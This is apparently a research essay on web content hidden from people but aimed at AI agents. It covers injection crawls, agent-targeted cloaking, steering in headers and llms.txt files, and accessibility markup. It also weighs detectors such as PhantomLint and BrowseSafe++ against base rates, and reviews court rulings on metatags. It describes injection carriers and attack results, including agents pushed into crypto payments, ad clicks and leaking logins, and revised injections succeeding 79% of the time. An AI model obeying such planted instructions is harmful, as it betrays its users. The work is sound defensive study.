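In 99% of the collection, the author tried to replace the model's task outright. This result follows largely from the search, since most of the phrases Khodayari and colleagues started from were orders to do that, though they present it as a finding about how people write injections. A search for such orders can't find an invented study, a fake institute or a row of dubious reviews. Visible persuasion of this sort, which outperformed hidden text in SearchGEO, has no stock phrase to search for. To tell it from ordinary marketing, someone would have to check whether the claims are true.

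The search also favours hidden text because it looks for explicit commands to AI systems. Such a command looks strange on a product page, so its writer has a reason to hide it, while a false claim about a clinical trial would look normal there. The 87% is therefore a fair estimate of how often people hide blunt commands, but not of how often they hide manipulation in general. The researchers describe their counts as a lower bound on explicit injections in text, and say they would miss indirect wording, most other languages, and instructions inside images.

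They also suggest that invisibility could help software detect injections. But in terms of Bayes' rule, their crawl measured only $P(H \mid M)$, how often manipulative content is hidden, and only for one crude kind of manipulation. It didn't measure how often honest authors hide content.

### Attacks that security companies have seen

Google's threat intelligence team also searched Common Crawl for known types of attack and found far more false positives than attacks. Many of the false positives were in research papers. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the team as finding mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners. Some sites carried commands meant to delete every file on the user's machine, but the team thought these were unlikely to work. Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025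 and February 2026, but it didn't estimate how common they were to begin with, so the rise is hard to interpret.

Security companies that monitor live traffic have described more serious cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a page that was advertising a scam in December 2025 and contained a hidden prompt meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real attack of its kind. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) says that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

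These cases show that criminals hide instructions for AI systems. Because the companies went looking for attacks, we can't use them to estimate how often hidden text is criminal. The scam page contained two deceptions, and only the one aimed at the reviewing system was hidden. The other, the advertisement, was visible because it had to reach shoppers to make money.

### Eight thousand sites with messages in their headers

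Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, read the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, and looked for any header that someone had written for an AI system. Each of these messages meets the visibility criterion if an agent's software passes the headers on.

Andrews found such headers on 7,959 sites. On 7,271 of them, the header points agents to another resource, most often a file called llms.txt that describes the site for language models. Another 139 sites used a header to record whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot. A few owners used headers to protest, with names such as X-AI-Makes-Us-Dumber. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and she judged 22 of those to be pranks.

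Of the sites that used this carrier to write to AI systems in secret, about 0.4% were trying to give them orders, and about 0.1% were doing so as more than a joke. Anyone who applied the visibility criterion here would accuse 7,959 site owners to catch 30. A filter that looked only for suspicious header names would do worse, because it would also flag another 910 sites Andrews found whose headers had nothing to do with addressing AI.

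Andrews's count of 30 sites doesn't conflict with the 1,640 hosts on which Khodayari and colleagues found injections in headers. Most of those hosts came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched for the injection phrases directly. In Common Crawl, at most 179 hosts had injections in headers, out of 1.2 billion addresses. That is at most 0.15 hosts per million addresses, close to Andrews's rate of 0.14 sites per million responses. The match is partly luck, since the number of sites doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pages. Unit 42's list of ten ways to deliver an injection doesn't include headers, as Andrews points out, so there is no reason to expect Unit 42's results to match those of either study.

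### Fetching one page under sixteen names

All of these searches can miss agent-targeted cloaking, in which a site sends AI agents different content from what it sends Common Crawl's crawler, because Common Crawl stores only what its crawler receives. In an October 2025 demonstration, the security firm SPLX fed AI crawlers invented facts using only a one-line check of the visitor's name, according to *the file nobody watches* (2026), from the trade publication webhosting.today.

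*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often sites send AI agents different content from what they send people. Its system, PARALLAX, requests a page under the name Chrome, then under fifteen other names in random order, then as Chrome again. The other names include Googlebot, Firefox, an invented research bot and AI fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. PARALLAX sends the requests two seconds apart, using the same software and network address. Almost nothing changes except the name, so a consistent difference in the response is very likely due to the name.

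The researchers then had to discount the ordinary changes that pages undergo between visits. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the first and last browser copies and $A$ the agent's copy. The distance $d$ between two copies is 0 if they contain the same five-word sequences and 1 if they share none. PARALLAX computes

$$\Delta = \min\{d(B_1, A),\; d(B_2, A)\} - d(B_1, B_2)$$

which is the distance from the agent's copy to the more similar browser copy, minus the distance between the browser copies. Wu and Davison had used the same kind of subtraction on search cloaking in 2005. Because one added sentence hardly changes $\Delta$ on a long page, a second score counts the words in sentences that neither browser copy contains, again minus the page's normal turnover.

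To decide how large a score is suspicious, PARALLAX makes a third Chrome request at a random point in the sequence and treats it as if it came from another visitor. Any difference it finds there is a false alarm. The researchers set the thresholds so that this request would raise an alarm on at most 1% of sites, and in the main sweep it did so on 0.9%. Checking for any difference in the text would have flagged 7.2% of sites for the extra Chrome request, nearly as many as the 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI names. An audit without the calibration would therefore have reported ordinary page changes as cloaking. The calibrated version found 97% of the changes planted on test pages.

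The main sweep, in October 2026, started from a ranking of the 10,000 most popular domains. After removing duplicates and domains that didn't reliably return a page to Chrome, the researchers had 4,705 sites. The table shows how often sites refused a visitor outright or sent it altered text:

| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again | 0.2% | 0.9% |
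| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

When sites treat an agent differently from a person, they most often refuse to send it the page. To find out what triggers the refusals, Chen and colleagues also varied the software and the network. Of the sites that admitted a full browser identifying itself as Chrome, 19.3% refused the same browser when it called itself ChatGPT-User, so the name alone could trigger a refusal. But sites refused a fake Googlebot about as often, which suggests that they distrust visitors whose identity they can't verify. Anthropic's real fetcher, working from an address that the company publishes, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it.

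Altered text was much rarer, and most of it had nothing to do with AI. Requests sent under AI names received it only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points more often than requests sent under the name of an invented research bot, and part of that difference came from ordinary prerendering.

The researchers then looked for text that addressed AI systems and was sent to agents but not to browsers. A language model flagged 177 sites, mostly because of block notices and sign-in prompts. The researchers reviewed the text by hand and kept four sites out of 4,705. Two sent coding agents documentation written for them, and one added an introduction for AI readers to its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent agents a bank's sponsored copy. Such text is better hidden than white text, because a visitor won't find it even in the page source, yet three of the four sites seem to have been trying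 to help.

Four is a lower bound. PARALLAX can't send requests from an AI company's own addresses, so it would miss a site that cloaks only for verified agents, apart from the 326 pages that the researchers fetched through Anthropic's product. It also reads at most three pages per site and ignores images. It mostly covers popular sites, and Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are rarer among the top 10,000 domains than further down the ranking.

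### The advertisement that readers didn't get

Chen and colleagues don't name the news publisher, but they match the case to a public report about Time magazine. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, Time had begun making Markdown copies of its pages for AI systems and was selling ad space in them. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. The ad technology company Mobian writes each ad as a list of questions and answers about the brand, and the client approves it. Mobian then puts the same questions to AI search engines to see whether the brand appears more often and is described more favorably.

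Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, told Digiday that "maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human", because a change in ChatGPT's answers about a brand could reach all its users. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports an objection from Vincent Schmalbach, the software developer who discovered the separate version of the site, that human readers don't know it exists or what information it gives the models.

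Time's agent advertisements open with a label that identifies them as sponsored and names the client. The label makes the advertisements less objectionable, but it helps the agent's user only if the agent passes it on. Fast Company Middle East points out that the label may be missing from the agent's answer, and that no settled standard requires an AI system to preserve it. If the agent drops the label, the user receives an advertiser's claims as though they were Time's reporting or the agent's own conclusion.

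The user could be misled in the same way if Time printed the advertisement on its ordinary pages and her agent read it there. Hiding it from readers mainly removes a check, because neither they nor the bank's competitors can see what the bank tells the models. The advertisement fails the visibility test with or without the label, even though the label is what could keep the user from being deceived.

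API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, tested Time's pages independently and confirmed that Googlebot gets the normal version, so the advertisements don't reach the crawler of Google, which has punished cloaking for two decades. The blog's author also reports being misled by his first test, in which he used a command-line program called curl and the site seemed to block GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. He built a theory about Time's business strategy on that result, but when he sent the same three names from a Python program, all three received the pages with advertisements. The site had apparently reacted to something about curl, and he never found out what. PARALLAX changes one signal at a time to avoid this kind of error.

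### Text that browsers receive and people may not see

PARALLAX also searched the agents' copies for wording typical of text aimed at models, such as remarks addressed to an AI assistant. It found such wording on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to browsers. Chen and colleagues conclude that such text is mostly visible to everyone, but browsers can receive text without displaying it. Saxton's bin page, for example, sent browsers all its hidden instructions, so PARALLAX would have found no difference between the browser's copy and the agent's.

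So the 76 sites don't contradict the finding by Khodayari and colleagues that most injections are hidden. Some of the 76 may have put their text in plain view, and others may have hidden it with styling. But an agent could not protect its user just by comparing its own copy of a page with a browser's copy, because it would find the text on only one of the 77 sites. It would also have to look for more than typical wording, because three of the four sites with agent-only text had no such wording, and the researchers found them only by reading.

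### Steering in llms.txt

Site owners can also address AI systems in public. An llms.txt file, in a format that dates from 2024, gives language models a short guide to a site. Anyone can read the file by typing its address, but hardly any visitors would think to. The visibility criterion doesn't specify whether "hidden" means that people don't normally see the content or that they can't access it, so it's unclear whether the file counts as hidden.

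In November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found an llms.txt file on 1,129 of the 10,000 most popular domains, or 11%. PARALLAX found the file on almost the same number, 1,144, but reports a rate of 17% because it divides by only the 6,648 domains that returned a web page.

Most of these files are plain guides. Chen and colleagues found that the files of about 70 sites included instructions on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. They tested 66 of these instructions on six open-weight models. Each model answered questions about the site from its homepage and the file, once with the instruction and once without. Answers matched the instruction 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% when it was absent. The second figure is probably so high because companies tend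 to describe themselves on their homepages the way they want to be described. Warning the models to treat web content as untrusted lowered both figures but left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 points.

Some sites give similar instructions in the Markdown versions of their pages, which they send to programs that request them. Two documentation sites tell the agent that the page overrides what the model learned in training, which is good advice if the software has changed since then. One company tells AI assistants how to describe it and which categories not to put it in. That could be a correction or an attempt to avoid an accurate label, and only someone who knows the company could tell which.

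Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers far more sites, with 584,107 files. It reports mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files, and promotional orders, such as an instruction to always recommend a product, in 102. Together these make up 0.7% of the files, compared with roughly 6% in the PARALLAX survey. Popular sites may try harder to steer models, since software generated about two thirds of Common Crawl's files from templates. The methods also differ. Common Crawl matched a fixed list of phrases and calls its counts lower bounds, while the PARALLAX team had a language model read the files.

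Only ten files in the larger collection matched the phrases for outright prompt injection, and six of those were false alarms, including a blog that explains how language models work. One of the other four belonged to a researcher looking for security bugs, who had labelled it clearly. In another, the author asked the model to become a catgirl. Signals Corps found injections in the llms.txt files of two of 113,457 sites.

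Few agents may ever read llms.txt files. *97% Of LLMS.txt Files Got No Requests, Ahrefs Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) describes a study of 137,000 domains by the marketing software company Ahrefs, in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests. AI systems fetching pages to answer a question made only 1% of the requests for the remaining files. Agents could start reading the files more often if more sites advertise them to agents directly, and 6,989 of the sites in Andrews's scan already did so in their headers.

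## Accessibility markup and other legitimate hidden text

The crawls show how often injections are hidden, but the last fraction in Bayes' rule also depends on how often honest authors hide text. Many of them do it for readers who can't see the page. A blind visitor's screen reader speaks image descriptions, button names and short notes that sighted visitors never see. A security guide that calls alt text or off-screen text invisible to humans is therefore correct only about sighted humans.

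### Text that blind people read

The alt text for a photograph of a bin might be "blue recycling bin with the lid open". Empty alt text tells the screen reader to skip the image, which is correct for decorative images. According to HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a survey based on a monthly crawl of 17 million sites, about 30% of images have empty alt text and another 13% to 14% have no alt attribute at all. Most of the others have 30 characters or fewer, and only about 1% have 100 or more. A planted instruction longer than a sentence or so would therefore stand out by its length, even though alt text itself is ordinary.

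ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) is a set of HTML attributes for parts of a page that plain HTML doesn't describe well. If a button shows only a magnifying glass, its author can add the ARIA label "Search". Other ARIA attributes tell a screen reader that a menu is open or that a message has just appeared. A label overrides the button's visible text, so a screen reader can announce a different name from the one on the screen. This mismatch is often accidental, and HTTP Archive warns that it confuses people who control a computer by voice, since they say the name they see.

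People who move through a page with the keyboard may have to step through every item in a long menu before they reach the article. A skip link, placed before the menu, lets them jump past it. Designers commonly keep the link off the screen until the keyboard reaches it, so sighted people see it only if they use the keyboard.

The fourth technique is visually hidden text, ordinary words with a CSS class such as "sr-only" ("screen reader only"). The class moves the words off the screen, clips them or shrinks their box to almost nothing, but leaves them in the accessibility tree. For example, a news site might have ten links that all read "Read more". Hidden words can complete each one, as in "Read more about the council budget", for someone who hears the links one after another. Khodayari and colleagues included all three methods among the signs they used to decide that an injection was hidden,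 listing large negative offsets, clipping, and boxes no more than one pixel wide or high.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). They require a text alternative for images that convey information, names for buttons and form fields, and a way to skip repeated blocks of content. They don't require ARIA or visually hidden text. A visible label can meet them equally well, and ordinary HTML elements are generally preferable to ARIA where suitable ones exist. But alt text normally isn't displayed, so a page with informative images can hardly meet the guidelines without some text that sighted visitors don't see.

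The law requires many site owners to provide accessibility markup. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 and holds a wide range of websites to a standard based on WCAG. American rules do the same for state and local government sites. Hiding text from sighted people therefore can't be sufficient for manipulation, since these laws require companies and governments to do it.

### Structured data, email previews and invisible characters

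Other hidden text is meant for software, or for people who will see it somewhere other than the page. HTTP Archive (2025) found structured data on half of all pages. A recipe site might list cooking time and servings in JSON-LD so that a search engine can show them under the link. Usually the same facts also appear in the visible text. If the two versions disagree, an agent may be misled, but an out-of-date price is a more likely cause than deliberate manipulation.

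Email newsletters also contain legitimate hidden text. Most mail programs show a line of preview text beside the subject, taken from the start of the message. Newsletter senders choose that line by putting a sentence at the top of the message's HTML and hiding it with CSS, so the recipient sees it in the inbox but not in the opened message. Some senders add a run of invisible characters after it to keep the newsletter's first words out of the preview. An agent reading the source finds a hidden sentence followed by dozens of invisible characters, which looks much like an attack.

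Invisible characters also have ordinary uses in several writing systems. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep two letters within a word from connecting, and leaving it out is a spelling mistake. In some Indian scripts, that character and its counterpart, the zero-width joiner, control how consonants combine. Many emoji also depend on the joiner. A family emoji can be several people linked by joiners, and software that deletes the joiners leaves a row of separate faces.

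Even the invisible tag characters that attackers have used to hide instructions from people have a legitimate use. The Scottish flag emoji is a black flag followed by tags that spell out a code for Scotland. A filter can keep the few recognised flag sequences and delete every other tag. Removing all zero-width joiners and non-joiners would damage much more legitimate text, because writers can use them in any number of words.

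### One flagged page in 20,000

This markup is common and becoming more so. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group at Utah State University, checked the home pages of a million leading sites and found ARIA on 79.4% of them. The average page had 106 ARIA attributes, including 25 that supply labels or descriptions. By 2026 the average had passed 133, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026). Skip links are less common. WebAIM found them on 13.7% of home pages, and one in ten of those didn't work, sometimes because the page's author had hidden the link in a way that made it unusable for everyone.

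For the visibility criterion, the most useful figure concerns visually hidden text, because its CSS is so similar to an attacker's. HTTP Archive's *2025 Web Almanac* (2025), which contains the accessibility survey, found one of the usual classes on 16% of desktop sites. The crawl by Khodayari and colleagues found confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. Let $M$ now mean that a page contains an injection, and $H$ that it contains text hidden for screen readers. The worst case for honest sites is that every page with an injection also has such text. Even then,

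$$P(M \mid H) \le \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} = \frac{9{,}676 / 1{,}200{,}000{,}000}{0.16} \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

so a filter that flagged every page with text hidden for screen readers would be right about at most one page in 20,000. If one page in five had such text, the figure would be one in 25,000.

The 16% is a share of sites, applied here to pages, and it misses sites that use other class names. Counting those sites would make the filter look even worse. The 8 per million could make the filter look worse than it is, because the crawl searched text for a fixed list of blunt phrases and the figure is therefore a lower bound. If the crawl missed nine injections out of ten, up to one flagged page in 2,000 would contain an injection, and if it missed 99 out of 100, up to one in 200, so nearly every flag would still be wrong. Some of the injections were notices against AI training or tests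 for bots, so fewer pages are hostile than contain an injection.

The worst case is also far from what the crawl found, since most of the injections weren't hidden the way screen-reader text is. The next table compares three kinds of hidden or faint text with the injections found in each. Its last column multiplies the usage rate by 1.2 billion pages, so those figures are rough.

| Kind of text | How common it is | Pages with an injection of that kind | Pages flagged for each one found |
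|---|---|---|---|
| Text in tiny boxes, clipped or off-screen, as for screen readers | 16% of desktop sites | At most 897 | At least 210,000 |
| Structured data | 50% of pages | 1,611 | 370,000 |
| Text with contrast below the cutoff | 79% of home pages | 1,463 | 650,000 |

The first and last rows may understate the number of injections, because 1,280 pages no longer contained the text or wouldn't load when the researchers checked. Even if all 1,280 belonged in the first row, the filter would flag about 88,000 pages for each injection.

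The cutoff in the contrast row would be a bad test for manipulation on its own. Khodayari and colleagues set it at 4.5 to 1, which is also WCAG's minimum for ordinary text (large text may go down to 3 to 1). WebAIM found text below the WCAG minimums on 79.1% of home pages, with about 30 instances per page. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) gives 83.9% for the following year. Most of this is presumably pale grey text that designers chose for its appearance. The researchers could use the cutoff because they had already confirmed that each text was an injection, but a filter that started from contrast would flag about four home pages in five.

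The same counts give a rough estimate of how strongly hiding indicates an injection. Of the 11,722 pages with injections, at most 8% hid one by the methods in the table's first row. If these pages also have ordinary screen-reader text as often as other pages do, about 22% of them would contain text hidden in one of these ways, compared with 16% of pages generally. Finding such text on a page would therefore multiply the odds of an injection by only about 1.4. If every injection that had disappeared was hidden this way too, the factor would be about 2. White text on a white background could be much stronger evidence, but neither survey counted how often honest authors use it.

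### Hidden from sight and from assistive technology

One possible fix is to count content as hidden only if neither a sighted person nor someone using assistive technology would perceive it. Alt text, ARIA labels, skip links and visually hidden notes would then not count as hidden, because screen readers can read all of them.

Both conditions are necessary, as the attribute aria-hidden shows. It removes an element from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen. A developer might use it on a magnifying-glass icon beside the word "Search" so that screen-reader users don't hear "Search" twice. HTTP Archive found aria-hidden on 66% of sites, and WebAIM counted 18 uses on the average home page, so the attribute alone is not a warning sign. It is more suspicious on an element that is also invisible, such as the one-pixel instruction on Saxton's bin page, because then it's hard to identify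 any person the text was meant for.

On that page, the refined criterion catches the comment, the switched-off block and the one-pixel element. It misses the alt text and the white text, because a screen reader would read both aloud. White text is the standard example of a hidden attack, so missing it is a serious drawback.

In the crawl, the refined criterion would let through as many as 18% of the 13,483 injections that Khodayari and colleagues classed as hidden. Of these injections, 10,779 were in places that browsers never draw, and another 281 were in elements switched off with CSS, which usually disappear from the accessibility tree as well. The criterion could miss the remaining 2,400 or so, which used faint, tiny, covered or off-screen text, because a blind visitor could hear that text unless it was marked aria-hidden.

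The refined criterion's false positives are a bigger problem. Closed menus, unopened dialog boxes and collapsed answers on a help page are hidden from everyone until somebody opens them, which is why search engines exempt them. About 40% of desktop sites use the ARIA attribute that marks such sections as open or closed, and 34% use the ARIA role for dialog boxes. Developers' comments, HTTP headers and much of a page's metadata never reach a person. Every response has HTTP headers, so if an agent's software passed on the raw response, the criterion would flag every page on the web and couldn't help identify which ones contained an injection.

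A stricter version could count text as hidden only if no action by the visitor would reveal it. Software applying this test would have to try every menu and button on the page, and comments and headers would still fail. An old defence against spam would also fail. In this defence, a site adds a form field that no person is supposed to fill in, and hides it from sight and from screen readers so that blind visitors don't fill it in by mistake. Any visitor who completes the field is probably a program, so the site discards the form. The field is meant to deceive programs, but few people would object to deceiving a spam bot. However, an AI agent filling in the form for a customer could also complete the hidden field, and the customer might never find out why the company didn't reply.

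Looking at each carrier separately helps somewhat. A developer's comment about a page's layout and a header that controls caching aren't addressed to an AI system, so a filter could ignore them. But in Andrews's scan, even the headers written for AI were almost all innocent.

### Attacks that a screen reader would read aloud

Accessibility text can also carry attacks, and the refined criterion does not flag any of these attacks as manipulation. Such text appeals to attackers because agents are meant to read it. OpenAI advised publishers to add descriptive ARIA roles and labels for its Atlas browser. An agent that ignored these labels would lose much of what makes the accessibility tree useful.

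Franklin and colleagues cite two experiments on this. Verma and Yadav (2025) put instructions in places such as metadata and ARIA labels on 280 static web pages. This changed between 15% and 29% of summaries, depending on the model. That is much higher than the 1.1% of trials in which models given HTML followed instructions from real sites, but a summary can change without the model following the instruction. The range also combines metadata with accessibility labels, so we can't tell from it how dangerous the labels are on their own.

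Johnson and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that read the accessibility tree. They planted "universal adversarial triggers", strings tuned by a program to work across many inputs, in a page's HTML. According to Franklin and colleagues, the triggers reliably made agents click on advertisements and give away login details. Tuned strings often look like gibberish, so an attacker has more reason to hide one than to hide a plausible false claim. The accessibility tree can therefore carry an attack even though it serves disabled people.

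This kind of attack seems to be rare on real sites so far. Khodayari and colleagues list only one injection in an image tag among the 15,387 they confirmed. But their phrase search could not have found tuned strings like those Johnson and colleagues used.

A blind person visiting the page would hear these attacks, either as an order to an AI assistant in place of a button's name or as a burst of nonsense. Blind visitors are therefore the people most likely to discover such an attack, which is also a nuisance to them. The original visibility criterion catches attacks in labels, but it also catches every honest label. An honest label such as "Search" differs from an order to reveal a password because it describes the button it belongs to.

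### Detectors that compare text with appearance

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a detector that flags text only if it both resembles a prompt and is hidden. The program first compares each passage with ten stock phrases such as "give a positive review". When it finds a match, it makes an image of that part of the document and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it to find out which words are visible. It raises an alarm if the suspicious words are in the file but not in the image.

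This avoids having to list every way to hide text. PhantomLint caught hidden prompts in all 26 test files that Murray made, including files with a font that draws every letter as a blank. It also approximates human sight better than a contrast cutoff, though Murray had to make the OCR worse to achieve that. The OCR could read off-white letters on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running it.

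Murray measured PhantomLint's false alarms on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, a rate of 0.092%. OCR had misread foreign letters in two of them and very small print in the third. With only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.27%. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in some accepted papers, so it's a little surprising that PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

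On 119 real documents containing prompts, PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 that had one and ignored the visible prompts in the other six. The test was easier than it looks because Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for common injection phrases, which were much like the ones the program matches against. The program's first step would probably miss a hidden false claim about a product.

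The low false alarm rate may not apply to the web either. The large test used only PDFs, and just two of the 26 web pages in the smaller test had no hidden prompt. If the rate were the same for web pages, PhantomLint would raise about 920 false alarms in a million pages and, at the crawl's rate, find at most 8 real injections. At most one flagged page in about 115 would then contain an injection. That is still a lot of false alarms, but the ratio is far better than one in 20,000 because PhantomLint considers the content of the hidden text.

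*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, to 38,675 pairs of web pages. The two pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections came from live sites that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page is available as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The researchers required the injection to appear in all four and moved it if it didn't. The benchmark therefore contains no purely hidden text, and a detector that looked only for hidden text would find none of the injections.

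The researchers asked 16 models to identify the attacked pages. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs from the same collection. The last column below is calculated from their reported accuracy and the fact that half of the pages were attacked.

| Detector | Format | Clean pages flagged | Attacked pages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 1.4% | 98% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 5.8% | 92% |
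| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 4.0% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 14.3% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HTML | 66.9% | 98% |

So detectors can find most injections without checking whether text is hidden, but they raise many more false alarms than PhantomLint did on conference papers. If injections were as common as in the crawl, even BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML would be right about only one in 1,700 of the pages it flagged. Detectors may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary pages, because the benchmark's clean pages are rebuilt copies of pages that had attracted suspicion. Web pages in general are also full of legitimate instructions, such as help text and button labels.

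The researchers' page collection gives some idea of how often suspicious-looking pages are harmless in daily use. They started with about 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged and added a sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three models vote on whether each page contained a working injection. The models found one in only 58,036 of 1,092,957 pages, or 5.3%, so about 19 of every 20 pages that looked suspicious enough to check were harmless by this standard. The votes could be wrong, and the figure doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy because it combines the classifier's alarms with the phrase matches.

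Chen and colleagues don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so their count of 58,036 pages with injections can't replace the crawl's rate of 8 per million. The count does support treating that rate as a lower bound, since one company's agent came across about six times as many pages with injections in a year as the crawl found in half of one month's archive.

### The cost of removing hidden text

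Before a page reaches the model, a developer who doesn't trust detectors could delete everything a sighted visitor can't see. This would remove at least 87% of the injections in the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, but also a good deal of content that agents need.

Deleting hidden text could leave more than a third of buttons on desktop sites without names, since 28% get their name from an ARIA label and 9% already have none, according to HTTP Archive. An agent with a screenshot might recognise the icons, but one that relied on text would have to guess which button pays for the order and which cancels it. It would also lose image descriptions, which can matter on a home page with the average of 59 images. It would miss closed menus until it opened them, and it would lose prices and dates in structured data. A blind user could then learn things about the page through her screen reader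 that were unavailable to her agent.

The test could also harm accessibility indirectly. If AI companies began to avoid or mark down sites with hidden text, owners would have a reason to remove it, and accessibility is already poor. WebAIM detected WCAG failures on 94.8% of home pages in 2025, and Agiledrop describes the 2026 results as the first clear reversal after six years of small improvements.

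Deleting hidden text would also leave every visible attack in place. All the injections in BrowseSafe++ are visible in a screenshot. In their original form, they succeeded only a few percent of the time, but when Chen and colleagues let a program revise each failed injection based on what the agent had done, the revised versions succeeded in 79% of cases on average. An attacker who learned that an agent discards hidden text could use visible text instead.

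Ignoring only comments and headers would provide some of the benefit while losing much less useful content. Together they held 8,562 of the confirmed injections, or 56%, and an agent shopping or answering questions for someone rarely needs either. A coding agent may need both, so even this rule depends on the task.

For the rest, the extractor could keep the text and label it, instead of deleting it or mixing it in with the visible words. It could mark a white sentence as white on white, for example, and alt text as the description of a particular image. The model would still get the button names and image descriptions, along with the cues that may have helped models resist injections in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues.

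## How courts, conferences and schools have judged hidden messages to machines

Unlike a filter, courts and conference organisers can ask who wrote a hidden message and why. They have ruled on such messages since the 1990s, mostly by considering the author's intent or the message's effect on people. A judge in Connecticut gave more weight to the hiding itself, partly because of rules that apply almost only in courts.

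| Hidden text | Kept from | Who judged it | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's trademark in a site's metatags | Visitors | US appeals court, 1999 | Effect on people searching for the rival |
| A competitor's names in a site's metatags | Visitors | EU Court of Justice, 2013 | Commercial aim and possible effect on buyers |
| Requests for praise in research papers | Reviewers | Machine-learning conferences, 2025 and 2026 | Aim |
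| Telltale phrases in papers sent out for review | Reviewers | The conference that planted them, 2026 | Aim, which the organisers thought legitimate |
| Orders to AI systems in a Brazilian court filing | The judge and the other side | Labour judge, 2026 | Affront to the court |
| Orders to AI systems in a Connecticut court filing | The judge and the other side | Superior Court judge, 2026 | Aim, and the hiding itself |

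### Trademarks in metatags

Brookfield Communications sold a database about the film industry under the name MovieBuff. West Coast Entertainment, a video rental chain, planned a website with a similar database and wanted to use the name in its web address and metatags. In *Brookfield v. West Coast* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western United States held that Brookfield was entitled to a preliminary injunction against both uses.

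The judges were concerned that someone searching for MovieBuff might land on West Coast's site and decide to stay, so West Coast would profit from Brookfield's reputation. They accepted that people who arrived at the site under its own name would know whose it was, but by then the search would already have diverted them. Lawyers call this initial interest confusion. The court compared it to a video shop putting up a roadside sign that gives its own exit as the exit for a rival's shop. Drivers soon discover the mistake, but some will rent from the nearer shop anyway.

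Anyone can see a roadside sign, so the argument didn't depend on the tag being hidden. The same ruling let West Coast use "movie buff", with a space, in its metatags, because that is ordinary English for a film enthusiast. The other phrase, also hidden, was unlawful because it referred to Brookfield's product.

Three years later, in *Playboy v. Welles*, the same court allowed hidden trademarks. Terri Welles, Playboy's Playmate of the Year for 1981, had put "playboy" and "playmate" in her site's metatags. The judges held that the words described her truthfully and helped people find her. But they refused the same protection to the abbreviation "PMOY '81", which she had repeated in visible text across the background of her pages, because she didn't need it to identify herself.

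*Brookfield* became a much weaker precedent after that. In 2004 Marsha Berzon, a judge on the same court, questioned whether trademark law should treat searchers as confused when they always know whose site they are visiting. In *Network Automation* (2011), the court noted that modern search engines no longer used metatags, which makes it hard to sustain a claim that the tags divert customers. It also told judges to consider what searchers see on the results page, including how advertisements are labelled.

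The EU Court of Justice addressed hidden text more directly in *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology* (2013). Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology (BEST) made sorting machines, and a competitor, Visys, had put BEST's name and product names in the metatags of Visys's own website. EU law defines advertising as a representation in any form, made in the course of trade, to promote goods or services. Visys could argue that a tag meant for a search engine is not a representation to buyers, because they never see it.

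The judges held that this didn't matter, because the definition of advertising covers indirect representations, and a tag that leads a person looking for BEST's machines to Visys can influence what she buys. They left the Belgian courts to decide whether these tags were misleading or otherwise unlawful. Under the ruling, advertisers can't escape the advertising rules by addressing a machine, but the ruling doesn't make it an offence to address one. By the same reasoning, the sponsored text that Time magazine sends to AI agents would probably count as advertising in the EU, whether or not anyone found it misleading.

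### Lying to a machine

English criminal law used to have a gap for false information given to machines. The older offences required deception, and lawyers generally thought that only a human mind could be deceived, so someone who entered false details into an automated system might not have committed any of them.

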